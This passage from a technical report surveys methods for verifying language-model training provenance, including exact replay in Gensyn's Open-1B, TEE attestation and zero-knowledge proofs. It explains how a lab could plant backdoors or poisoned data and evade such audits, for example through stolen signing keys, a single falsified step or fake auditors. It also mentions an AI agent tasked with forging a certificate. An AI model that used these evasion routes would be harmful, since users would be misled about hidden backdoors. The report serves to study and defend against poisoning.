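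If a lab extracted the keys, it could sign a record of a training run that never happened. The record would pass every outside check, and the detection rates would no longer hold. A lab could also try to tamper with the parts of the recorder that run in the same Python process as its own code. The software checks these parts for signs of tampering, but Liu and Sharma call this protection best-effort.

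Liu and Sharma tested the packaged software with an AI agent rather than a professional security audit. They told the agent, which ran Moonshot's Kimi K3, to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data, and it failed after eight hours. This is some evidence that the program is not trivial to break, but a lab could assign a team of specialists to it for months. Liu and Sharma say only that the obfuscation is a reasonable boundary. It may well be for their main purpose, a public leaderboard where researchers certify how they trained their models. A lab that wants to put a backdoor in software used by thousands of companies has more reason to break the obfuscation than those researchers do.

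The certificate also doesn't cover the weights the trainer started from. Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer cannot hide much in them, because the verifier can inspect them. A public seed like the one Choi and colleagues propose would make this assumption safer for a model that starts from random numbers. But if the trainer starts from someone else's weights, as with R1 1776, inspection can easily miss a backdoor in them.

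## Open-1B and exact replay of every training step

*Training Witnesses* replays steps on the lab's own machine because the same hardware rounds numbers the same way, so outsiders have to trust the recording software. If a training step gave exactly the same result on any machine, outsiders could replay it themselves without the lab's recorder and reject any difference instead of allowing for rounding. In September 2026, the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model it had trained this way. Donaghy and colleagues, who built it, call it the first fully auditable open-source language model and say that anyone can check any step of its pretraining on ordinary hardware.

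Gensyn has a commercial interest in reproducibility. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network, with its own cryptocurrency token, where AI models settle bets about real events. Traders have more reason to accept a settlement if anyone can rerun the model and get the same answer. This interest is a reason to be cautious about Gensyn's cost comparisons, but less so about its central claim, which outsiders can test.

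### Earlier methods

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed a method of exact replay for a customer who pays a service to train a model and wants to catch any cheating. The service calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and then rounds, which removes most of the differences between types of GPU. When a number falls close to a rounding boundary, the service records which way it rounded, so that an auditor replaying the training can round the same way.

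Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, took a different approach that Open-1B later followed. They wrote RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that are bitwise reproducible (they give the same result to the last bit on different machines). In their scheme, a customer gives the same job to several trainers. If the results differ, a referee finds the first step on which the trainers disagree, narrows the dispute to a single operation, and recalculates only that. The scheme requires at least one honest trainer, so the trainers must be unlikely to collude or share a fault, as they might if they all rented the same data centre.

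Open-1B uses RepOps for the whole pretraining of a language model and invites the public to act as auditors.

### How Gensyn makes different machines agree

Rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added, so RepOps adds them in the same fixed order on every processor, even where another order would be faster. Several smaller causes of disagreement between processors remain.

Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$. The exact product is 5.6088. Some processors multiply and subtract in a single operation and round once, which gives 0.0088. Others round the product to 5.61 first and get 0.01. RepOps makes every processor use two separate operations.

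Averages cause a similar problem. A CPU divides by the count, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal of the count, which can round differently. With rounding to three digits, $2 \div 3$ is 0.667 while $2 \times 0.333$ is 0.666. Open-1B's code averages over six machines, so Gensyn made both the cluster and the auditor's computer multiply by the same reciprocal.

Apple's GPUs also treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while most other processors keep them. RepOps treats them as zero on every machine, following what Donaghy and colleagues describe as their general rule of limiting all machines to what the least capable one can do.

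The same seed produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own generator. Open-1B uses a generator that calculates the $i$-th random number directly from the seed and $i$, so the number is the same whichever processor computes it and however many processors share the work.

The seed, which is 42, also fixes the order of the data. One generator picks which collection supplies the next document, a second orders the files in each collection, and a third orders the documents in each file. The code joins the documents into a single stream and cuts it into windows of 4,097 tokens. If there are $R$ GPUs, window $m$ goes to GPU number

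$$r = m \bmod R.$$

Changing the number of GPUs changes which one reads a window, but not what the window contains or which training step uses it.

Finally, the GPUs have to combine their results. Each one works out how its share of the batch would change the weights, and the cluster adds these up. Ordinary communication software picks the order of the sum to suit the network, which an auditor with a single computer could not imitate. Gensyn's version always adds the eight GPUs of a machine in ascending order and then pairs the machines. If $M_0$ to $M_5$ are the totals from the six machines, the cluster calculates

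$$\big[(M_0 + M_1) + (M_2 + M_3)\big] + (M_4 + M_5).$$

### Replaying one step

Gensyn published a hash for every training step and a checkpoint for every hundredth. Step 50,001 is therefore a convenient one to audit.

1. The auditor downloads the checkpoint from step 50,000, which contains the weights and the optimiser state. The auditor hashes it and compares the result with the hash that Gensyn published for step 50,000.
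2. The auditor's computer regenerates the 1,152 windows of text that the cluster used in step 50,001, about 4.7 million tokens.
3. It plays the part of each of the 48 GPUs in turn. For each one it runs six small batches of four windows and averages the slopes. It adds these averages up in ascending order, and after every eighth GPU it has the total for one machine. It combines the six totals in the order shown above.
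4. It updates the weights and the optimiser state, hashes the result and compares this with the hash for step 50,001.

The auditor's computer holds only a few of these totals in memory at a time and can move some to disk, so a small machine can do the same work as a cluster, but more slowly.

If the hashes match, the update used exactly the declared text and code. One extra document in the batch would change the hash, and so would the small alterations that Su and colleagues hid within the tolerance of a distance check. If the hashes differ, other people can replay the step. They will get the published hash if the first auditor had a faulty memory chip, and the first auditor's hash if Gensyn's record is false.

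An honest lab should never fail this test if RepOps behaves identically on all supported hardware. Engineering problems split Gensyn's run into seven segments. After each restart, the cluster repeated some steps, and Gensyn compared the new hashes with the old ones to check that the run had resumed correctly. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one cluster, and the paper reports no results from replaying steps on a laptop or another type of GPU.

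### What the run cost

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 29.5 days. Training took 27.8 of those days, and failures and repairs took the rest. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, the full 29.5 days would cost about $68,000.

To measure how much reproducibility slows training, Gensyn trained the same architecture on the same stream of data with a speed-optimised version of PyTorch, the standard training software. The table shows how many tokens per second each version processed.

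| GPUs | PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | RepOps, 16-bit numbers | RepOps, 8-bit numbers (used for Open-1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one machine) | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| 48 (six machines) | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

Open-1B's version was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch more. On a faster network, it might well have stayed closer to 6.8. Neither figure includes hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing on, as it was throughout the real run, six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this extra time by calculating the hashes on the GPUs.

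Gensyn chose 8-bit numbers to make the slowdown bearable. With 16-bit numbers in both versions, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. But the coarser numbers made the model worse. By the end of training, Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats (natural-log units) higher than the PyTorch version's, so on a typical prediction it gives the correct next token a probability about 18% lower ($1 - e^{-0.2} \approx 0.18$). For comparison, Open-1B's own loss on unseen text fell by 0.2 nats between its 50 billionth and 400 billionth tokens.

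Its test scores are also well below those of OLMo 2 1B, Ai2's model of similar size.

| Test | Open-1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 30.0 | 50.1 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 16.8 | 25.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.2 | 26.1 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25.9 | 26.9 |
| Average of ten tests, including these five | 25.4 | 31.9 |

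This gap is a poor measure of how much reproducibility lowers test scores, because Ai2 trained OLMo 2 1B on ten times as much text. Gensyn says it trained on fewer tokens because of the slowdown, so part of the gap is an indirect effect of reproducibility. Comparing against the PyTorch version would be much fairer, but the paper doesn't report that version's test scores.

### Cheaper ways to get exact results

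Much of the slowdown comes from supporting many kinds of hardware. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) instead required the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights, replayed 2,100 steps and got identical results every time. Making the training exactly repeatable and keeping records lengthened it by 13% to 50% for the 7-billion-weight model, with the higher figure for longer texts. These runs lasted a few hundred steps and trained only a small set of added weights, so they don't show how much the method would slow a full pretraining run on a cluster.

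Requiring the same hardware is not a great burden when anyone can rent an H100 by the hour, but it rules out checking the result on different manufacturers' chips. If an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary CPU and an Apple laptop all produce the published hash, a flaw in one manufacturer's chips cannot explain the match. Wheeler's second compiler gave the same kind of assurance.

Two of the three researchers behind the 2024 method have since looked for a way to avoid slowing the trainer down. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses tests on NVIDIA GPUs to work out how the chips round and in what order they add, so that a CPU can reproduce their matrix multiplications exactly. The CPU's results matched the GPU's in every test, across three generations of GPU and three number formats. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in training, but an auditor would still need an exact account of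 the rest, including how the cluster combined its results.

### Sharing out the audit

One person could not easily audit all of Open-1B's training. In Gensyn's speed test, each H100 in a single machine processed about 5,260 tokens per second. At that rate, one H100 should take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about two and a half years to replay the full run. Gensyn doesn't say how long a step takes on a consumer GPU or a laptop, but it would presumably take longer.

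Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many people each check a few steps. If a coordinator assigns every step to an auditor, the audit needs 80,957 replays, which would take about 21,000 H100 GPU-hours, or $42,000 at $2 per hour. A university or government agency could pay for that on its own.

If volunteers pick steps at random, many will repeat one another's work. With $N$ steps, the expected number of picks before somebody has checked every step is

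$$N\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right) \approx N(\ln N + 0.577),$$

which is roughly 960,000 for Open-1B, about 12 times as many as with assigned steps. Most of the effort goes on the last few steps, because by then nearly every pick lands on a step that somebody has already checked.

| Random replays | Steps nobody has checked (expected) |
|---|---|
| 80,957 | 29,800 (37%) |
| 243,000 | 4,000 (5%) |
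| 405,000 | 550 (0.7%) |
| 960,000 | fewer than 1 |

The released checkpoints make isolated random steps even less attractive. To check step 12,345, a volunteer has to start from the checkpoint at 12,300 and replay 45 steps. It makes more sense to assign the 810 stretches between checkpoints, each of which would take one H100 about 26 hours. Even if volunteers picked stretches at random, they would need about 590,000 step replays to cover the whole run instead of 960,000, because there are fewer stretches than steps. Gensyn could make single steps easier to audit by publishing a checkpoint for each one, but at about 16 gigabytes per checkpoint, this would take 1.3 million gigabytes of storage.

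Volunteers might do better by starting with steps that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues tried this by ranking steps by how unusual their reported loss and update size were. In three runs they used the wrong learning rate on five steps each, and the most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 altered ones. When they skipped updates instead, the same method found only 1 in 15. With enough checks for a 90% chance of picking an altered step, audits that used the ranking took 49% and 67% less time than random sampling in two tests with wrong learning rates, but 38% longer in a test with skipped updates. A lab that plants a backdoor can make the altered steps look ordinary, so auditors of an untrusted lab shouldn't rely much on such rankings.

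### Why a single unchecked step matters

The published hashes don't limit how much a lab can change the weights during a step. A lab that secretly trained its finished model for an hour on 500 extra examples could record the hour as one step. Every later step would replay correctly, because each replay would start from the altered weights. Auditors could compare the checkpoints before and after the step to look for an unusually large change, but an hour of light training might not stand out.

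The hashes therefore give complete protection only once somebody has replayed every step. After 243,000 random replays, a lab with one false step would still have a 5% chance of escaping detection. If it had spread its cheating over ten steps, its chance would be about one in ten trillion, so a dishonest lab that expected an audit would falsify only one step.

A user with little time should start at the end of the run, because a backdoor planted there is most likely to survive. Replaying the last 57 steps, which follow the final regular checkpoint, would take about 28 hours on one H100.

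A dishonest lab could deceive users who rely on other people's replays by opening hundreds of accounts and using them to report that its false step matched. If a fifth of all auditors were fakes and a coordinator randomly assigned three auditors to each step, the chance that all three auditors of the false step were fakes would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. As with Verde's trainers, exposing the lab takes only one honest auditor for that step, not an honest majority, because anyone who doubts the auditor's report can replay the step.

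Gensyn has released an app for auditors, but neither its paper nor its token filing gives the number of steps outsiders have checked, and no public count appears to exist. People can therefore audit Open-1B, but they are not yet known to have done so. *Verde* acknowledged that trainers would need payment for extra work of this kind. Volunteers auditing a small research model have even less reason to finish, because few people depend on the result.

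### Does Open-1B deserve to be called fully auditable?

Gensyn's label covers pretraining only. Open-1B is a base model, so anyone who wants a useful assistant has to post-train it, and hidden behaviour could enter then. Training on example answers is mathematically much like pretraining, so exact replay should work for it too, as it did for Xia and colleagues. Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model generates its own training text. An auditor would have to reproduce every token of that text, as well as the programs that scored it. According to Blockworks, the AI models used to settle bets on Gensyn's network run in software that produces bitwise-identical output on any supported hardware, so exact replay of reinforcement learning may be possible, but Open-1B doesn't test it.

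Auditors may also have to trust the RepOps library. Donaghy and colleagues list it among the things they provide but call it "proprietary" in their conclusion, so it is unclear whether auditors can read and change its source code. If they can't, they are checking Gensyn's results with Gensyn's own program. A malicious library could act like Thompson's compiler by recognising Open-1B's training data and secretly making the same change to the weights on the cluster and on every auditor's computer, so all the hashes would match.

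There is no evidence that RepOps does this, and a trick that had to work identically on four kinds of processor would be difficult to write. Still, the best check would be the one Wheeler proposed for compilers, in which somebody unconnected with Gensyn writes a second version and sees whether it produces the same hashes. The paper describes the order of the sums and the main rounding rules, but an independent programmer would need every detail. *Hawkeye* suggests that outsiders can work out many of these details themselves.

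Gensyn also overstates what an audit can show about the data. Donaghy and colleagues write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in the model. An auditor can be certain which documents went into it, but working out what biases they caused is a separate and much harder task. A poisoned document in the published data would be in both the cluster's batch and the auditor's, so the step would replay perfectly. Open-1B's data contains 332 million documents, so nobody is likely to find a few hundred poisoned ones by reading.

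The choice of data helps a little, because Gensyn took all its text from four public collections assembled by others and applied only a few simple filters, such as dropping code files larger than one megabyte. A reviewer could download the collections, apply the same filters and check that Gensyn had planted no documents of its own. This check would not rule out documents planted by the people who built the collections or by anyone whose web pages are in them.

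### What a complete audit would prove

A complete audit must regenerate the starting weights from the seed, replay every training step, and check that the file people download has the final hash. If all three succeed and the replay software is sound, the provenance claim is true for Open-1B's base model.

No remedy discussed so far establishes this for weights that a lab has released. It would rule out an insider who edited the finished file and a lab that trained on undisclosed examples. It would also make the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues very hard to plant, because that attack requires the developer to choose the starting weights, and the developer of Open-1B could choose only the seed. (A dishonest developer could try many seeds and keep a favourable one, but 42 is such a common choice among programmers that it hardly looks like the result of a search.)

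Replay cannot show whether the code and data were clean to begin with. During development, Gensyn's 8-bit attention code returned slopes of zero for one group of weights, so those weights were not learning from the data as they should. Gensyn noticed because another part of the model grew steadily to compensate, and it fixed the code before the final run. An auditor who replayed the faulty version would have reproduced the mistake exactly, and every hash would have matched. Deliberate sabotage in the published code would also pass a replay, although a reviewer can read code much more easily than 332 million documents.

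Zingg and colleagues accept that verifiable training has worked for models with about a billion weights. But they judge that it is not yet efficient enough for frontier models and that whoever does the checking needs a lot of computing power.

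## Training attested by secure hardware or proved cryptographically

Exact replay made Open-1B nearly seven times slower to train, and outsiders still have to repeat every step to verify the run. Attested training can be verified without repeating it. The lab trains its model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot alter it. The chip then signs a record that links the code, the data and the resulting weights. Liu and Sharma used scrambled software to protect their recorder and its signing keys, whereas a TEE uses hardware.

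### How attested training works

Zingg and colleagues outline the procedure, and Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, describe a working version.

1. The lab loads its training program and settings into the TEE. The chip hashes what it loads, and this hash is called the measurement.
2. The program reads the training data and hashes it while reading, so the lab cannot swap a file between the hashing and the training.
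3. The program trains the model and hashes the final weights.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the other hashes. It uses a private key that should never leave the hardware, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key.

If $m$ is the measurement, $D$ the data, $w_0$ the starting weights and $w_T$ the final weights, the report needs to contain

$$\big(m,\; h(D),\; h(w_0),\; h(w_T)\big)$$

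where $h$ is the hash function.

The user checks that the report's signature traces back to the manufacturer, which shows that a genuine chip produced the report. The user also checks that the measurement matches the published code, the data hash matches the published data, and the hash of the final weights matches the downloaded file. These checks do not require a GPU, but hashing the data requires downloading it first.

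Attestation by a trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't require anyone to repeat the run, so it doesn't matter that training rarely produces the same weights twice. Reinforcement learning should also be easier to cover than it is with replay, because the model can generate its training text inside the TEE and nobody has to reproduce that text later. But the programs that score the answers would also have to run inside the TEE, because otherwise the lab could change what the model learns by changing the scores.

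### A lab that trains on a secret file

Suppose a lab publishes 1,000 data files but also wants to train on an unpublished file containing 500 examples that plant a backdoor. The table shows what happens if it tries.

| What the lab does | What the user finds |
|---|---|
| Adds the file to the data that the program reads | The data hash doesn't match the 1,000 published files |
| Changes the program so that it trains on the file without hashing it | The measurement doesn't match the published code |
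| Edits the report to show the hash of the 1,000 files | The signature is invalid |
| Trains honestly inside the TEE, then trains on the file outside it | The downloaded weights don't match the report |
| Publishes the file along with the other 1,000 | Every check passes |

A lab that has continued training outside the TEE could get a new report by loading the altered weights back in and training them for one more step on legitimate data. The chip would sign an accurate report of that step. The user can catch this only because the report includes the hash of the starting weights, and no earlier report shows how those weights were produced.

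Reports therefore have to form a chain. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) builds one by putting the hash of each input's report into the report for the next stage. For a model like Olmo 3, the chain would have to cover every stage from pretraining to the end of post-training, including the merging of weights, because a lab could hide anything in a stage without a report.

Users also need someone to read the training program. If the program downloads a web page during training without hashing it, the lab can put poisoned text on that page and every check will still pass. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attestation guarantees which computation took place, but not that it was correct.

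Attestation also doesn't stop a lab from trying many random seeds and releasing the model it prefers, unless the lab has to derive the seed from a hash of the data, as Choi and colleagues propose.

### Systems built so far

Duddu and colleagues trained six small models entirely inside Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a trusted execution environment that protects a single program on a CPU. Hashing and signing added almost no time compared with training inside SGX without them, but this comparison excludes the much larger slowdown from training without GPUs. One text classifier with about 2 million weights took 59 hours to train.

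Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel used the company's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect a whole virtual machine. They fine-tuned BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results. They describe their speed tests as preliminary and say that support for attesting GPUs was still a problem. They also cite Chrapek and colleagues, who fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 inside Intel's TEEs with less than 10% overhead.

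NVIDIA's H100 GPU has its own trusted execution environment. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines it with Intel's TDX. The protected virtual machine obtains a signed statement of the GPU's configuration and includes it in its own attestation report.

They also dealt with datasets too large for the TEE's memory. The data stays on an ordinary disk, where the lab could alter it at any moment, and the training program fetches documents in random order. The program therefore hashes each document as it arrives and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order. One way to do this is to multiply them:

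$$H = h(d_1) \times h(d_2) \times \dots \times h(d_n) \bmod q$$

where $q$ is a very large prime number. Anyone with the published documents can calculate the same $H$. Because the product is the same in any order, it identifies the documents but not the order in which the model saw them. The measured code and seed have to fix that.

Training a large model takes many GPUs, which constantly exchange data. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much protecting this traffic slows training. They trained two models on a single machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. The GPUs calculated at nearly full speed in both cases, and the extra time with protection on came entirely from encrypting the data they sent one another.

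| System | Hardware | What it covers | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Intel CPU with SGX | Full training of models with 12,290 to 14.7 million weights | At most 0.32%, compared with SGX alone |
| Spoczynski and colleagues | Intel CPU with TDX | Fine-tuning of BERT and a ranking model | Under 8% |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel CPU with TDX, NVIDIA H100 | Common operations on language models | Under 11% |
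| Asad and Grunseid | Intel CPU with TDX, eight NVIDIA B200s | Training speed for models with 41 billion and about 43 billion weights, without attestation | 10% to 13% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Chantasantitam and colleagues aimed for low overhead relative to the same work in a TEE without their system, so their figure probably excludes the overhead of the TEE itself.

Attested training looks far cheaper than exact replay. If hardware protection made Olmo 3's training take 13% longer, it would add about $360,000 to the $2.75 million cost. For exact replay, a slowdown like Open-1B's would raise the cost to about $18 million.

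The 13% may be optimistic for a run of that size. Ai2 used up to 1,024 GPUs, or 128 machines like the one tested. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which they say is harder to handle under this protection. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the technology's overhead looks low. Every machine in a cluster would also have to attest, because the cluster adds up updates from all of them and a single unprotected machine could contribute poisoned ones.

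Zingg and colleagues conclude that attested training has so far worked only for small models and fine-tuning, but that GPUs with TEEs may soon remove this limit. The B200 results make that plausible in terms of speed, but nobody appears to have released a large language model with attested pretraining.

For labs with older GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise that splits training between a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU, which holds the model and generates the random numbers, and an ordinary GPU, which does the heavy calculations. The TEE checks the GPU's calculations by repeating a random sample of them, so it can miss errors outside the sample.

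### Who has to be trusted

Attested training lets users trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the lab. With the GPU systems above, they have to trust that both Intel and NVIDIA designed their chips honestly and without serious mistakes, kept their certifying keys secret, and issued certificates only for genuine chips.

Researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a processor is doing, such as how long an operation takes. A leak of training data matters little if the data is already public. But with a leaked signing key, a lab could sign a report of a training run that never happened, and the report would pass all four checks. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it to the manufacturers to address. Su and colleagues call hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

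A manufacturer can repair a flaw and stop certifying the affected chips. This helps future models more than existing ones, because if a lab could have stolen a key before the repair, users cannot tell whether its old reports are genuine.

Physical attacks are a bigger concern in attested training than in ordinary uses of TEEs, where a company normally wants to protect its data from the cloud provider that runs the machine. In attested training, the untrusted party is the lab itself, which may own the machines and can keep them in its own building for months. Yet Spoczynski et al. and Chantasantitam et al. both exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Chantasantitam et al. also checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but the check assumes that the hardware works as described.

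A lab could reduce this concern by renting machines from a company it doesn't control, because it would then need help from that company's staff to tamper with the hardware. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both offer GPUs with TEEs.

### Would a US chipmaker's signature satisfy everyone?

Intel and NVIDIA are both American, so some users will worry that the US government could order them to sign a false report. Zingg and colleagues discuss the related problem of digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the digital systems it depends on. They point out that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those controls only concerned access to models, but they show why a foreign government might not want to depend on an American company for models or for truthful signed reports.

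How much a user should worry about a false report depends on who made the model. A false report can help hide a backdoor only if the lab trained on something it did not declare, so the chipmaker and the lab would normally have to cooperate. The US government is unlikely to help a Chinese lab hide a backdoor. NVIDIA's signature on a Chinese model should therefore reassure a user in Brazil more than its signature on an American model, where one government could pressure both companies. A Chinese user of an American model would have good reason to want other evidence.

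This argument covers only deliberate forgery by the chipmaker. A lab that has stolen a signing key could forge attestations without the chipmaker's help. In theory, a chipmaker could also build hardware that tampers with training without the lab's knowledge, but planting a useful backdoor that way would be very difficult because the model doesn't exist yet when the hardware is built.

Chantasantitam and colleagues say their design can work with other TEEs. A country that doesn't trust American companies could in principle use chips from a manufacturer it does trust. But users elsewhere might distrust that manufacturer for the same reason.

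### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would allow users to verify training without trusting any manufacturer. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For training, the statement is roughly that the lab knows a dataset $D$ for which

$$h(D) = c \quad \text{and} \quad \operatorname{Train}(D, w_0) = w_T.$$

The verifier sees the hash $c$, the training program, and the starting and final weights or their hashes. The data stays secret.

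To construct the proof, the lab writes the whole training run as an enormous set of equations, one for each basic operation. It commits to all the intermediate values so that it can't change them later. Many proof systems then combine the equations using random numbers that the lab could not have predicted. In simplified form, let $e_i$ be the error in equation $i$, which is zero if the lab did that operation correctly. The verifier checks that

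$$r_1 e_1 + r_2 e_2 + \dots + r_n e_n = 0$$

where each $r_i$ is random. If even one $e_i$ is not zero, the sum will still come to zero only with probability $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of values each $r_i$ can take. (The arithmetic is modulo the prime $p$.) Proof systems make $p$ so large that this practically never happens. The proof therefore covers every training step, unlike a replay of a random sample.

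Checking the proof can be quick for the user, but constructing it takes the lab a great deal of computation. Duddu and colleagues cite an experiment by Garg and colleagues (2023) with logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer. One training pass through 262,144 records, including constructing the proof, took 72 seconds. Each record had 1,024 attributes, so a basic model of this kind would have only about 1,000 weights. Neural networks are harder to handle, partly because they use functions that don't reduce neatly to addition and multiplication.

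A more recent system, by Sun and colleagues (2025), is much faster. Liu and Sharma report that it takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, an update that took one second at that size would take about 53 minutes for a model with 32 billion. A run with as many updates as Open-1B's, about 81,000, would then take about eight years. Language models also train on millions of tokens per update, which could make the process much slower still.

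This is a rough extrapolation, and a lab could spread the work over many machines. But Zingg and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and Liu and Sharma all judge these proofs too computationally demanding or too slow to be practical for training large models.

*ZKPROV* (2025) has a narrower aim. A designated authority first approves a dataset. The provider then proves that it used the approved dataset's record in its proof, that a committed set of weight changes leads from the base model to the provider's model, and that a particular answer is linked to both. The verifier learns nothing about the dataset's contents or the weights, and the time to check the proof doesn't grow with the number of layers. However, to establish the provenance claim, a user needs proof that training on the approved data produced the weight changes, not only that those changes turn one model into the other.

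### What a proof about secret data can show

If a lab keeps its data secret, a full proof of training can still support a limited form of the provenance claim by showing that the weights came only from the dataset with hash $c$. But a proof for a dataset with 500 poisoned examples would be equally valid, so the proof does not support the clean-input claim.

The same is true of attested training when the data is secret. Zingg and colleagues therefore say that attestation gives the public a full guarantee only for fully transparent models, and that users could not verify a closed model with it.

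They are right about ordinary users, but the hash is still useful because it commits the lab to one dataset. If a regulator or court later obtains the data, it can check that the lab has handed over the files it trained on, rather than a copy with the poisoned ones removed. An auditor who inspects the data under a confidentiality agreement can do the same. The public then has to rely on the auditor for the claim that the data is clean, but not for the claim that the model was trained on it.

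A lab can also prove particular facts about data it doesn't reveal. Duddu and colleagues used a TEE to attest the proportions of different sexes and races in two datasets, which added 0.36% and 2.05% to the processing time. In principle, their approach works for any property that a program can measure. A lab could show that no document in its data mentions a certain company, or that it ran a published filter on every document and removed everything the filter flagged.

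Proofs that training data passed a filter can help address a specific suspicion about the data. They are weak evidence that a lab is honest, because a dishonest lab can test its poisoned examples against the filter in advance.

Differential privacy is more promising because it limits the influence of poisoned documents that nobody has found. It is a property of a training method, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes how to certify it. The TEE clips the influence of each example, or checks that the GPU has done so, and adds random noise that the lab cannot choose. In the simplest version of the definition, adding one document can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee. For $k$ documents,

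$$P(\text{backdoor with poison}) \le e^{k\varepsilon} \, P(\text{backdoor without poison}).$$

Suppose a model trained without poisoned documents has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring a certain backdoor. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, adding 250 poisoned documents could raise that chance to at most about 12 in a million, since $e^{2.5} \approx 12$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the multiplier would be $e^{250}$, so the guarantee would be worthless. A stronger guarantee requires more noise, and Zingg and colleagues report that differential privacy is already expensive and makes a model's answers significantly less useful. A setting strict enough to stop 250 poisoned documents would probably make a large language model much less capable.

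## What DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models would need

Open-1B is the largest language model discussed here whose whole pretraining outsiders can replay exactly, but few people would choose it over a model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. Those companies could offer some of the same evidence for their own models, but how much they could offer depends on what they publish, what records they saved during training, and whom they would allow to inspect those records.

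### What the three companies disclose

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash with 284 billion. DeepSeek explains their design and training settings down to the learning rates and batch sizes, but it is much vaguer about the data. It started from V3's pretraining data, filtered out mass-produced web pages, and added more long documents and multilingual text. V4-Pro's training text came to 33 trillion tokens, which DeepSeek describes only by category, such as web pages, code and mathematics, without giving sources or proportions in the section on data.

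Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes part of a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency to "refined training and data recipes" but identifies no dataset. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed the training datasets and methods as undisclosed at that point. Moonshot later published a 47-page technical report. According to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the report explains the model's architecture and post-training, and Moonshot also released useful code, including fast routines for K3's new attention method. Other labs can build on this material, but users can't learn from it which documents K3 was trained on.

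Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, some of which earlier Qwen models generated. The Japanese technology site @IT (2026) reports that the 27-billion-weight version of the newer Qwen 3.8-Max has a permissive licence, while the licence for the 2.4-trillion-weight version limits commercial use. Neither licence is evidence of how Alibaba trained the model.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 questions about pretraining, such as how the developer acquired its data and how much compute it used. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, V3 scored 5, V3.2 scored 4 and V4-Flash scored 3. Qwen 3, the newest Qwen model in the audit, scored 5. None of the 27 open-weight releases, including all the DeepSeek and Qwen entries, met the requirements for training code access or replicable data.

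DeepSeek's falling score does not mean it withdrew anything, because Islam and Zaman counted an older document only if the developer had stated it still applied to the newer model. They also used a language model for the first round of scoring, but both then checked the results.

Chinese developers can be much more open than this. An open research community built MAP-Neo, a 2024 model with 7 billion weights, with partners that included the Chinese company 01.AI and Canada's University of Waterloo. They published the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints. Islam and Zaman put MAP-Neo in a group of 14 open releases that scored between 14 and 18. But the model is small, and its makers gave up less commercial advantage than DeepSeek would by publishing V4's data.

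### What *Nature*'s referees obtained

DeepSeek-R1 has had unusually extensive formal review for a language model, because DeepSeek submitted its report to *Nature*. Eight referees examined the report before publication in September 2025. One was Lewis Tunstall, who had helped lead the Open-R1 project.

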